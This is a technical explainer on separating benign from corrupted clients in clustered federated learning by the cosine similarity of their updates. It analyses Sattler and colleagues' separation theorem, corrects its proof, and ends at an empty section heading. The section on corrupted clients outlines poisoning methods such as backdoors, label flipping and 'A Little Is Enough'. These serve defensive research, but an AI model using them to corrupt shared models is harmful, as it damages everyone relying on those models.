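# Separating benign from corrupted clients in clustered federated learning by the cosine similarity of their updates

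## Federated learning, corrupted clients and the angle between updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they were produced, such as on people's phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name and its standard algorithm. One motivating case was the phone keyboard, where the best data for a model that predicts the next word are private messages, which few people would want to upload. Each participating device, or client, improves the current model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called its update.

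This keeps the data private but also prevents the server from inspecting them. A client with mislabelled examples or a hostile owner sends a list of numbers in the same format as everyone else's. McMahan and colleagues mention clients that send corrupted updates but leave the problem outside their scope. One later idea is to group the clients whose updates point the same way and look for the corrupted clients in a group separate from the rest. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019) introduced the grouping technique in *Clustered Federated Learning*, mainly to give each group of similar clients its own model. They mention adversaries as a special case.

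### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a parameter vector $w_t$, which is long even for a small model: one network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters. The server sends $w_t$ to a random selection of clients. Client $k$ then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the error grows fastest), moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. It ends at new parameters $w^k$, and its update is $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$. The server adds the weighted mean of the updates to the old parameters:

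$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples across the participating clients, so a client with 300 examples gets three times the weight of a client with 100. If a client takes a single step on all its data, its update is its gradient times a negative constant, and the angle between two such updates is the angle between the two gradients. After many local steps, this holds only roughly.

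Studies of corrupted clients tend to simplify the set-up. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, compared eight ways of combining updates. They gave all $K$ clients equally many examples, so each client's weight is $1/K$, and had every client take part in every round, because a random selection could contain more corrupted clients than benign ones.

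A single client can move a mean anywhere. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this in one line for any weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with non-zero weights. Let $U$ be whatever result the attacker wants. If the attacker controls client $n$ and sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

the sum comes out as exactly $U$. Take ten clients with equal weights and a model with one parameter. Nine benign clients send $+1$. An attacker who wants the mean to be $-5$ sends $-59$, since $(9 - 59)/10 = -5$.

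A corrupted client needs to know the other updates to hit a chosen target, but it can do damage without knowing them. When Li and colleagues had 5 of 20 clients add random noise to their updates, the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 80% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could set the bad client's weight to zero if it could identify that client.

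### Benign clients whose data differ

If one data set were split among the clients at random, each client's loss would on average equal the loss over the whole set, and the data would be i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). In practice, a client such as a phone holds what its owner types and photographs, so the distribution differs from client to client and the data are non-i.i.d.

That term covers several different situations. Let $x$ be an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ its label. The data of client $i$ follow a distribution $P_i(x,y)$, which factors as $P_i(x|y)\,P_i(y)$ or as $P_i(y|x)\,P_i(x)$. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) sorts the cases by which factor changes between clients. Two of these cases matter most for detecting corrupted clients.

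Under label skew, the class proportions $P_i(y)$ differ between clients while $P(x|y)$ stays the same. Phones in Australia hold more pictures of kangaroos than phones in Norway, but kangaroos look the same on both, and their owners label them the same way. A model that recognises every class could in principle serve everyone.

The other case is disagreement about labels, which the survey calls concept shift: $P_i(y|x)$ differs, so the same input has different labels on different clients. Sattler and colleagues imagine a classifier of attractive faces where half the clients find people with glasses attractive and the other half do not. No single model can be right for both halves. (In their terms such clients are incongruent, meaning that no one set of parameters minimises the loss of all of them at once.)

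The survey lists three more ways clients' data can differ. Inputs can vary in style, as handwriting does in slant and stroke width. One label can cover things that look different, such as parked cars with and without snow. Some clients also have far more data than others. *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (2024) describes how to imitate the first two with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by thickening or thinning the strokes on some clients or by rotating the images.

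Real data probably mix all of these, but according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, most work with artificial splits has used label skew, which needs only a labelled data set and a rule for dividing it up. The usual rule uses the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's class proportions from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix and $\alpha$ is a positive number. As $\alpha$ grows, every client's mix approaches $p$, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the skew increases and each client ends up with a single class.

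Skew in the clients' data lowers accuracy even when no client is corrupted. With 100 clients, each holding 500 CIFAR-10 images, Hsu and colleagues got 30.1% accuracy from plain federated averaging in the most skewed settings. Adding momentum at the server, a running accumulation of past updates, raised this to 76.9%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training on pooled data.

Another common method draws, for each class, the share of images that each client receives. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five clients in which the draw for one class is (0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20, 0.03), so the second client receives 52% of that class's images. Li and colleagues use this method with $\alpha = 0.1$, which leaves each client without any examples of some classes. Nguyen and colleagues classify values of $\alpha$ up to 0.1 as extreme,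 1 as a common moderate setting, and 100 or more as close to i.i.d.

Values of $\alpha$ are not strictly comparable between the two recipes. With ten equally frequent classes, $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$ gives each class a parameter of $\alpha/10$, whereas the class-by-class version normally gives each client a parameter of $\alpha$, so the same $\alpha$ produces a more uneven split in the first recipe.

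Nguyen and colleagues warn that a fixed $\alpha$ mainly changes label proportions and can make training look more accurate and stable than it would be in deployment. Passing a Dirichlet test also shows only that a defence against corruption can handle benign clients with unusual mixtures of classes, because the test includes no benign clients who disagree about the labels.

### What corrupted clients send

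A corrupted client is one whose data or update is wrong, through a fault or by design. It is called Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, a term that covers crashes and transmission errors as well as attacks. Most tests use the same few kinds of corruption.

- Random noise: the client adds random numbers to its update. Li and colleagues use a mean and a variance of 0.1.
- Sign flipping: the client reverses its gradient at every step and so climbs the loss instead of descending it. It needs no knowledge of the other clients.
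- Label flipping: the client trains correctly on false labels. Li and colleagues replace label $l$ by $L - l - 1$, where $L$ is the number of classes, so that with ten classes 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, show that an attacker can also aim at particular classes and leave the rest largely unharmed.
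- Backdoor: the client trains the model to give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, and to behave normally otherwise. Overall accuracy hardly moves, so the server has little reason to look.
- "A Little Is Enough": Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, hide the attack inside the spread of the benign updates. For each parameter the corrupted clients estimate the mean and standard deviation across clients and send the mean plus $z$ standard deviations, with $z$ small enough that some benign clients probably lie further out.
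- Inner product manipulation: Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, try to make the inner product of the server's combined update and the true gradient negative, so that the model moves uphill. The corrupted clients send the average benign update multiplied by $-\epsilon$.

With 24 corrupted clients out of 50, Baruch and colleagues' method gives $z = 1.75$. In their experiments, corrupting 20% of clients was enough to halve the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model.

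The effect of inner product manipulation on a plain mean depends on $\epsilon$. If $M$ of $K$ clients are corrupted, a formula in Li and colleagues implies that the mean equals the benign average times $(K - M(1+\epsilon))/K$. They test two values of $\epsilon$ with 5 corrupted clients out of 20. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the factor is 0.625, so the model moves in the right direction but more slowly. At $\epsilon = 100$ it is $-24.25$, so the model takes a much larger step in the wrong direction. With this share of corrupted clients, the sign changes at $\epsilon = 3$. A small $\epsilon$ can still defeat some defences. Xie and colleagues use one to break Krum, a rule that keeps the single update closest to its neighbours. The attack works because short reversed updates lie close together and not far from the benign ones.

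### Cosine similarity

Krum measures straight-line distance. The methods that concern this reference measure angle instead, through the cosine similarity of two updates:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the inner product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The value is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and $-1$ for vectors in opposite directions.

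The vectors $a = (3, 4)$, $b = (30, 40)$ and $c = (5, -12)$ have lengths 5, 50 and 13. The inner product of $a$ and $b$ is $90 + 160 = 250$, so their cosine similarity is $250/(5 \cdot 50) = 1$. The inner product of $a$ and $c$ is $15 - 48 = -33$, so their cosine similarity is $-33/(5 \cdot 13) \approx -0.51$.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 45 |
| a, c | −0.51 | 16.1 |
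| b, c | −0.51 | 57.7 |

The distance from $a$ to $c$ is much smaller than the distance from $a$ to $b$, but cosine similarity treats $a$ and $b$ as identical, although $b$ is ten times as long. Ignoring length is often useful, because a client with ten times as much data takes ten times as many local steps per pass, and a longer update from such a client is no sign of a fault. But as Li and colleagues point out, an attacker can enlarge an update without changing its direction. Cosine similarity doesn't detect this, and the oversized update goes into the mean at full length.

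### From similarities to groups

The server can use agglomerative clustering to group clients by their pairwise similarities. Every client starts as its own group. At each step the algorithm merges the two most similar groups, and it stops when the desired number remains, usually two. The linkage defines the similarity of two groups. Single linkage uses the similarity of the most similar pair with one client in each group, and average linkage uses the mean similarity over all such pairs.

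The choice can change the answer, as it does for these four clients:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both versions first merge A and B, whose similarity is 0.9. Under single linkage, the similarity of {A, B} to C is then 0.6, the larger of 0.3 and 0.6. This exceeds the 0.5 between C and D, so C joins A and B, and D is left alone. Under average linkage, the similarity of {A, B} to C is only 0.45, the mean of 0.3 and 0.6, so C and D merge instead, and the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}. Single linkage groups C with A because C is similar to B, even though the similarity between A and C is only 0.3.

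Sattler and colleagues choose the split that makes the highest similarity between clients in different groups as low as possible. Single linkage finds this split, and here that similarity is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the even split. The clustering defence that Li and colleagues test uses average linkage and averages only the updates from the larger group, on the assumption that most clients are benign. On this matrix the two groups would be the same size, so there would be no larger group to choose.

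Suppose the server separates the clients into {A, B, C} and {D}. D may be flipping its labels, or it may be a benign client with photographs of only one class. Alternatively, A, B and C may be three corrupted clients working together. The sixteen numbers in the matrix are consistent with all three explanations, and the algorithm would have produced two groups even if every client were benign. When can a server use the similarity of updates within a group to identify the corrupted clients?

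## Why updates oppose each other when one model cannot fit all clients

Cosine similarity can expose corrupted clients only if it depends on something about the clients. Sattler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the similarity between two clients' updates depends on whether their data come from the same distribution. Their argument considers the case where joint training ends in a compromise between clients that need different models.

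### Congruent and incongruent clients

Let $R_i(w)$ be the risk of client $i$, meaning the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ over the distribution $P_i$ of that client's data. Clients are congruent if some parameters $w^*$ minimise every client's risk at once, at least compared with nearby parameters:

$$R_i(w^*) \le R_i(w) \quad \text{for every client } i \text{ and every } w \text{ near } w^*.$$

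Clients are incongruent when no single model can fit all their data, either because they disagree, like the clients with different views on faces with glasses, or because the model is too simple. In one experiment, Sattler and colleagues had 20 clients jointly train a model to predict the next word, and gave each client news articles on only one of four topics. The shared model settled at a perplexity of about 42 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better). Once the clients trained in separate groups by topic, perplexity fell below 36 for all of them. Every client had genuine articles, so incongruence alone is not evidence of corruption.

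Corrupted clients are not always incongruent with the benign ones either. Label flippers are incongruent because they attach a different label to the same image. A client that plants a backdoor may be congruent. If the trigger never occurs in benign data, a large enough model can minimise everyone's risk by giving the right answer on ordinary inputs and the attacker's answer on triggered ones. Benign clients with label skew can also be congruent, so in the ideal case label flippers conflict with the benign clients but clients with unusual class mixtures do not. This difference is the theory's main attraction for detecting corrupted clients.

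Ordinary federated learning assumes that all clients are congruent. Sattler and colleagues assume only that the clients can be divided into groups that are each congruent. This assumption is weak because putting every client in its own group nearly always satisfies it. The hard part is finding larger groups. They first look for a two-way split, which they call correct if clients with the same distribution always end up on the same side. A correct split can leave several distributions on one side, which later splits can separate.

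### The case of two distributions

Suppose that every client's data come from one of two distributions, with risks $R_1$ and $R_2$, and that each client has so many examples that its own loss equals the risk. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the shares of all examples that the two groups hold. The clients then jointly minimise

$$F(w) = a_1 R_1(w) + a_2 R_2(w).$$

If training converges, it ends at a stationary point $w^*$, where the gradient of $F$ is zero:

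$$a_1 \nabla R_1(w^*) + a_2 \nabla R_2(w^*) = 0.$$

One possibility is that both gradients are zero, in which case neither group has anything to gain from a small change to the model. Otherwise neither gradient is zero, and

$$\nabla R_1(w^*) = -\frac{a_2}{a_1}\, \nabla R_2(w^*).$$

The factor in front is negative, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Clients in the same group have the same gradient, so the cosine similarity of two clients' gradients is 1 if they share a distribution and $-1$ if they do not. A server could sort all the clients into the two groups by comparing each with any single client.

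Suppose a model has two parameters. Group 1 holds three quarters of the data, and its risk is half the squared distance from $w$ to $(0, 0)$. Group 2 holds the rest, and its risk is half the squared distance to $(4, 8)$. The averaged risk is lowest at $(1, 2)$, where the gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $(-3, -6)$ and their cosine similarity is $-1$. Group 2's gradient is three times as long because it has a third of the weight and the weighted gradients must cancel. At $(10, 0)$, far from this minimum, the gradients are $(10, 0)$ and $(6, -8)$, and their similarity is 0.6. Moving in roughly the same direction would reduce both groups' risks there, so the similarity gives little sign of their conflict.

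Sattler and colleagues conclude from non-zero gradients that the two distributions are incongruent. This follows if the risks are convex, or bowl-shaped, because when some parameters suit both groups perfectly, any minimum of the average risk also suits both. But a neural network's loss is not convex, so training may stop at a poor compromise between two congruent groups even though better parameters exist elsewhere. Opposed gradients therefore show only that the groups conflict at the point where training stopped.

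### Limited data and more distributions

A real client has few examples, so the gradient on its own data, $\nabla r_i$, differs from the true gradient of its distribution, $\nabla R_{I(i)}$, where $I(i)$ is the number of the distribution that client $i$ draws from. The client's relative noise is the length of this error divided by the length of the true gradient:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\|\nabla R_{I(i)}(w^*) - \nabla r_i(w^*)\|}{\|\nabla R_{I(i)}(w^*)\|}$$

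The separation theorem requires $\gamma_i < 1$ for every client. An error of relative length $\gamma$ can turn a gradient by at most $\arcsin \gamma$, which is 30° for $\gamma = 0.5$. In the worst case two clients with the same distribution err in opposite directions, and the angle between them is the sum of the two deviations. Their similarity is therefore at least the cosine of that sum:

$$H_{ij} = -\gamma_i\gamma_j + \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,\sqrt{1-\gamma_j^2}$$

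If both clients have the same relative noise, this simplifies to $1 - 2\gamma^2$. It equals 0.98 for $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.5 for $\gamma = 0.5$, and it approaches $-1$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

With more than two distributions, the true gradients can cancel without being exactly opposite. Three gradients with equal weighted lengths cancel at 120° to each other, where their similarity is $-0.5$, and four can cancel with every similarity at $-1/3$. For $k$ distributions, some two-way split always keeps the gradients on different sides at least $\pi/(k-1)$ apart: 180° for two distributions, 90° for three, 60° for four. Sampling error can close part of that angle. The theorem's upper bound on the similarity of two clients on different sides of the best split is

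$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{k-1}\Big) H_{ij} + \sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{k-1}\Big)\sqrt{1 - H_{ij}^2},$$

taken for the worst pair of clients. This is the cosine of $\pi/(k-1)$ minus the combined deviation of the two clients. If the deviation exceeds $\pi/(k-1)$, the bound is 1 and has no content.

For three distributions and $\gamma = 0.2$, clients with the same distribution have a similarity of at least 0.92, and clients on different sides of the best split have a similarity of at most 0.39. The difference between the lowest similarity within a distribution and the highest similarity across the best split is the separation gap:

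$$g = \min_{I(i)=I(j)} \cos(\nabla r_i, \nabla r_j) \; - \; \min_{c_1 \cup c_2}\; \max_{i \in c_1,\, j \in c_2} \cos(\nabla r_i, \nabla r_j)$$

Here it is at least 0.53. If $g$ is positive, the best split is correct, because any two clients on different sides are less similar than any two clients with the same distribution, so they must have different distributions. With two distributions and equal noise, the theorem's bounds make $g$ positive whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.71, and this limit on $\gamma$ falls as $k$ rises. A server cannot compute $g$, because the first term of $g$ requires knowing which clients share a distribution.

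The converse, that the split is correct only if the gap is positive, is too strong, although Sattler and colleagues also state it. In the earlier matrix of four clients, suppose that A, B and C share a distribution and D has another. The best split, {A, B, C} and {D}, is correct, but the gap is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$.

All these bounds describe the worst case. Sattler and colleagues almost always got a correct split in a simulation with 100 dimensions, three times as many clients as distributions, and normally distributed gradients and errors, even with more than ten distributions and relative noise $\gamma$ above 1. In high dimensions, independent random errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the gradient, so the cosine similarity of two clients with the same distribution is about $1/(1+\gamma^2)$. For $\gamma = 1$ this is 0.5, compared with $-1$ in the worst case.

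### Proving the theorem

The bound within a distribution follows from plane geometry. A client's noisy gradient lies in a ball around the true gradient, with a radius of $\gamma$ times the true gradient's length. The noisy gradient deviates most in direction when it lies along a tangent from the origin to the ball, which makes an angle with the true gradient whose sine is $\gamma$. The same reasoning limits how much errors can reduce the angle between two different gradients.

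The rest of the proof depends on a lemma. If $k$ vectors with positive weights sum to zero, they can be split into two sets so that the angle between any two vectors from different sets is at least $\pi/(k-1)$. In a plane, Sattler and colleagues arrange the vectors in a circle by direction and form the two sets by cutting the circle at the two widest angles between neighbours. The angles between neighbours sum to $2\pi$, and none exceeds $\pi$, since otherwise all the vectors would lie on one side of a line and could not cancel. The $k-1$ angles other than the widest therefore sum to at least $\pi$, so the second-widest is at least $\pi/(k-1)$.

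For more than two dimensions, the 2019 preprint projects all the vectors onto the plane of the closest pair from different sets, assuming that projection never makes an angle smaller. That assumption is false in general. The vectors $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$ point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. They sum to zero, and any two of them are 109.5° apart. Projection onto the plane of the first two vectors sends both of the others to $(-1,0,0)$, so the angle between the last two shrinks to zero. Sattler and colleagues again claim "strong mathematical guarantees on the clustering quality" in the abstract of the 2021 journal version.

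The lemma is true all the same, and a different argument proves it in any number of dimensions. Suppose that it fails for some set of $k$ vectors, and link any two vectors that are less than $\pi/(k-1)$ apart. Every two-way split then has at least one link across it, so the links connect all the vectors, and $k-1$ of them form a tree that reaches every vector. Mark the directions of the vectors as points on the unit sphere and walk round the whole tree along the surface, using each link once in each direction. The walk is a closed curve through all $k$ points, and its length is less than

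$$2(k-1)\cdot\frac{\pi}{k-1} = 2\pi.$$

A closed curve shorter than $2\pi$, the length of an equator, lies in an open hemisphere. *What is differential geometry* (2020) proves this "hemisphere lemma" for the ordinary sphere. In any dimension, it follows from a lemma in *Characterizing unit spheres in Euclidean spaces via reach and volume* (2022) that a closed curve meeting every equator has length at least $2\pi$. A shorter curve therefore misses some equator and stays on one side of it. Let $u$ be the direction of the hemisphere's centre. All $k$ vectors have a positive inner product with $u$, so their weighted sum does too and cannot be zero, which contradicts the starting condition.

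Another weakness in the proof affects the bound itself. Sattler and colleagues apply the lemma to the true gradients, but training cancels the gradients on the clients' actual examples, which include errors. For example, suppose two groups of ten clients have equal amounts of data and $\gamma = 0.6$ throughout, which is within the theorem's limit. If nine clients in each group err as far as possible in one direction and the tenth errs in the opposite direction, with the second group mirroring the first, the two tenth clients can be 44° apart while each is 74° from the rest of its own group. The best split then wrongly puts these two clients on the same side.

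Applying the lemma to each group's average gradient, including its errors, fixes the theorem. However, errors can then close twice as much of the angle between groups, so with two distributions the guarantee holds only for $\gamma < 0.5$. The difference probably matters little for benign clients, because their errors are independent and largely cancel in an average. Corrupted clients, however, can make their errors point in a similar direction.

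### How much data a client needs

The gap should widen as clients hold more data, because more examples mean less relative noise. Sattler and colleagues tested this with 20 clients in four groups. Each group swapped its own pair of labels. For example, one group might relabel every 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1. The clients trained a convolutional network, a standard image classifier, for 50 rounds, making three passes over their own data in each round.

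The gap grew steadily with the number of examples per client. On MNIST, about 20 examples were enough to make it positive, even though only four of them, on average, belonged to the two swapped classes. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, clients needed about 500. The conditions were favourable because, apart from the swaps, every client held a random sample of the same data, so none of the noise came from label skew.

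With too much noise, the method can make a permanent mistake. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three clients and a single parameter $x$. The gradient of client 1 is $x$ and that of client 2 is $x - 1/2$. Client 3's gradient is $x$ or $x - 1$ with equal probability, which averages to the gradient of client 2, so clients 2 and 3 belong together. At $x = 1/4$, where the paper evaluates the split, client 2 has a gradient of $-1/4$, but half the time client 3 has a gradient of $+1/4$, the same as client 1. When that happens, the algorithm separates clients 2 and 3, and it never reunites them because it only divides groups. Client 3's sampling error at $x = 1/4$ is twice as large as its expected gradient, so $\gamma = 2$ and the theorem does not apply. (The expected gradients average to zero at $x = 1/3$, not $1/4$, but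 the gradients have the same signs there.)

### Updates as stand-ins for gradients

The theorem is about gradients, but clients normally send updates, each of which is the sum of many small steps. Sattler and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to justify substituting updates for gradients. If the loss is smooth and the learning rate is low, the gradient changes little during one pass over the data, so the steps add up to roughly a multiple of the gradient at the starting point. In their experiments, updates from three passes separated the groups better than full gradients did. The gap became positive with fewer examples and after fewer rounds, which they call surprising.

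The federated averaging rule gives a reason for using updates that doesn't require a Taylor expansion. The model stops moving when the clients' weighted updates cancel. If there are two groups and all the clients within each group send the same update, the two groups' updates must point in opposite directions at that point, however many training steps produced them.

With several local steps, though, the model settles at a different point. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, 2026) analyses this shift for quadratic losses. On a loss with curvature $h$, $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ take a client a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta h)^K$ of the way to its own optimum. For example, suppose two equally weighted clients train a single parameter. The first client's loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at 0, and the second's has curvature 4 and its minimum at 1. Their gradients cancel at 0.8. With $\eta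 = 0.2$, training settles there if each client takes one step per round, but at 0.73 if each takes two. As the number of steps grows, the settling point approaches 0.5, because each client's local training ends closer to its own optimum. In that limit, the updates cancel at 0.5 even though the gradients there are 0.5 and $-2$.

*The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) gives an upper bound on this kind of shift, which may be small in practice. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022), Wang, Das and colleagues measured the average update at the point that minimises the averaged loss and found it close to zero on many realistic federated tasks, even where the clients' gradients differed widely. In their explanatory example, all clients share one labelling rule, so the result may not carry over to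 groups with swapped labels. The shift matters little for clustering, because the updates oppose each other wherever training settles.

Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2025), in *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption*, prove a theorem that does not assume convergence and applies to the updates of any single round. They write each update as the mean update of its group plus a deviation, and define $\rho$ as an upper bound on the lengths of the deviations divided by a lower bound on the lengths of the group means. If $\rho \le 1/2$, two clients in the same group have a similarity of at least $1 - 8\rho^2$. Two clients in different groups have a similarity of at most $4\rho$ plus the highest similarity between any two group means. For $\rho = 0.1$, a server can therefore recover all the groups if the similarity between every two group means is below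 0.52.

This theorem assumes that the groups' updates point in different directions, which Sattler and colleagues derive. It also covers groups whose labels do not conflict. In the experiments of Zuziak and colleagues, the groups were benign clients that held different classes or different class proportions.

### Which premises a corrupted client can break

Sattler and colleagues describe an adversary as a client that alters its local data to build some behaviour into the shared model. Such a client still trains in the ordinary way, so its altered data can count as one more distribution in the theorem, but the theorem is harder to apply to other corrupted clients.

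| Premise of the theorem | Does it bind a corrupted client? |
|---|---|
| The client's data come from one of $k$ distributions | It binds a label flipper, whose distribution includes the false labels. A client that invents its update needs no data. |
| The client sends the gradient of the loss on those data, or an update close to it | No. Sign flipping, random noise and inner product manipulation all violate it. |
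| The client's relative noise is below 1 | No. The client can choose an error of any length and direction. |
| Training has reached a point where the weighted gradients cancel | This depends on all clients together, but one corrupted client can prevent it by changing its update every round. |
| Every distribution has a non-zero true gradient at that point | No. If the model has learned a backdoor, the attacker's gradient can vanish along with everyone else's. |

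Benign clients can violate the last premise too. Suppose three equally large groups have quadratic losses with the same curvature and minima at $-1$, 0 and 1. Training settles at 0, where the middle group's gradient is zero. Its clients' updates therefore contain only sampling error, which may point in either direction.

With sign flipping, updates oppose each other early in training and stop doing so once it settles, which is the reverse of the order the theory describes. Suppose that 20 clients have equal amounts of data from one distribution and that 5 of them reverse their gradients. The mean of the gradients they send is $(15 - 5)/20 = 1/2$ of the true gradient, so training still moves in the right direction and stops only where the true gradient is zero. Before that, a benign client and a sign flipper have a similarity of about $-1$. At the stationary point both send only noise, so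 the similarity no longer distinguishes them. Label flippers may instead look much like benign clients early on and oppose them once training settles.

Even if a corrupted client satisfies every assumption, a correct split only separates clients by their data distribution. It does not identify which distribution is corrupted, because every equation in the two-distribution derivation stays true when the labels 1 and 2 are swapped.

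## How many clusters there are

Clients can have more than two data distributions, because benign clients may differ from one another and corrupted clients may have different aims. The server doesn't know the number of distributions, $k$. Sattler and colleagues' method doesn't need $k$ as an input, because it keeps dividing clusters in two until every cluster passes a stopping test. But $k$ still matters, because the theorem's guarantee weakens quickly as $k$ grows, and a defence that divides the clients only once treats them as if $k$ were 2.

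### The guarantee for each k

Suppose that every client has the same relative noise $\gamma$, and let $\theta = \arcsin\gamma$ be the largest angle by which sampling error can turn a gradient. Two clients with the same distribution are then at most $2\theta$ apart. According to the theorem, two clients on different sides of the best split are at least $\pi/(k-1) - 2\theta$ apart. The split is certain to be correct if the second angle is larger than the first:

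$$2\theta < \frac{\pi}{k-1} - 2\theta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma < \sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{4(k-1)}\Big)$$

With the correction to the theorem's proof, which doubles the error allowed between groups, the 4 in the formula becomes a 6.

| $k$ | Angle $\pi/(k-1)$ | Limit on $\gamma$ as stated | Limit after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90° | 0.38 | 0.26 |
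| 4 | 60° | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 45° | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 20° | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so each client would need about 66 times as much data to keep the stated guarantee when $k$ rises from 2 to 10.

In Sattler and colleagues' simulation in 100 dimensions, the splits were almost always correct even with $k$ above 10 and $\gamma$ above 1, far outside these limits. The limits are so strict because they allow for two unlikely arrangements at once. In the first, the groups' gradients all lie in one plane and fan out over a half circle in equal steps. These gradients can cancel only if those in the middle have almost no weight, so real gradients can approach this arrangement but never reach it. In the second, clients with the same distribution have errors in exactly opposite directions, in that same plane. Neither arrangement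 occurs with random vectors in 100 dimensions. Ten random gradients are nearly at right angles to each other, whereas neighboring gradients in a fan of ten would be 20° apart. Even at $\gamma = 1$, the similarity is about 0.5 within a distribution and near 0 between distributions.

Real models have far more than 100 parameters, but clients that train on similar images move many of them the same way, so their gradients can differ in fewer directions than random vectors can. The limit for a neural network is probably between those given by the table and the simulation. The label-swapping tests are a better guide, since their four groups separated with only tens or hundreds of examples per client.

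### Repeated two-way splits

The server finds the best two-way split by single-linkage clustering, stopping when two clusters remain. The computation grows with the cube of the number of clients.

The result is optimal. Let $s$ be the highest similarity between a client in one final cluster and a client in the other. Within each cluster, a chain of pairs with similarities of at least $s$ connects all the clients. Any other split breaks one of these chains, so it separates some pair with a similarity of at least $s$.

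The full method alternates training and splitting. All clients train one model until the average update is close to zero. If every client's update is also small, one model suits all clients and the server stops. Otherwise, the server splits the clients into two groups, and each group continues training its own copy of the current model. Separating $k$ distributions takes $k-1$ correct splits.

The threshold for a "short" update determines the number of clusters. If it is too high, conflicting groups stay together, and if it is too low, the server keeps splitting clients that belong together. Once all the clients in a cluster share one data distribution, the true gradient at the cluster's stationary point is zero and the clients' gradients consist only of sampling error, so the threshold has to be above the typical length of that error.

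A second test rejects doubtful splits. The server can compute $\alpha_{cross}$, the highest similarity across the proposed split. If no client's relative noise exceeds $\gamma_{max}$, clients with the same distribution have a similarity of at least $1 - 2\gamma_{max}^2$. The split is therefore correct if this is greater than $\alpha_{cross}$, and the server accepts it only when

$$\gamma_{max} < \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{cross}}{2}}.$$

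For the earlier matrix of four clients, $\alpha_{cross}$ is 0.5 and the limit is also 0.5. If $\alpha_{cross}$ were $-0.5$, the limit would be 0.87. The rule does not include the number of distributions because the server measures the similarity across the split instead of using a worst-case bound. Measuring it also avoids the weaknesses in the theorem's proof.

The rule compares clients two at a time, so a corrupted client cannot make the server separate two benign clients with the same distribution, as long as their noise is below $\gamma_{max}$. But the server has to guess $\gamma_{max}$, and guessing too low allows incorrect splits. Corrupted clients can also block a correct split. Three of them, spaced at 45° steps between two opposed groups, raise $\alpha_{cross}$ from $-1$ to 0.71 and lower the limit from 1 to 0.38.

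Sattler and colleagues tested the whole procedure on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients in four groups. Each group applied its own random permutation to all ten labels, so the same picture could have up to four labels. During the first 50 rounds the clients trained a single model, and accuracy levelled off at about 20%. The first split, at round 50, separated one group, whose accuracy immediately rose by 25%. Further splits at rounds 100 and 150 separated the rest, and accuracy ended close to 60% for all clients. In the experiment with news articles on four topics, the method found the four groups with splits at rounds 30, 60 and 90.

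After the third split on CIFAR-10, the separation gap was below zero in every cluster. Sattler and colleagues take this as a sign that the clustering was complete, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap can never be positive in a cluster with a single distribution, because any two clients on opposite sides of a split also have the same distribution.

None of these clients was corrupted, but the run also shows that a single cut can leave conflicting groups together. After round 50, one cluster still contained three groups with conflicting labels, and a defence that stopped splitting there would have kept averaging their updates.

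### Three groups and one cut

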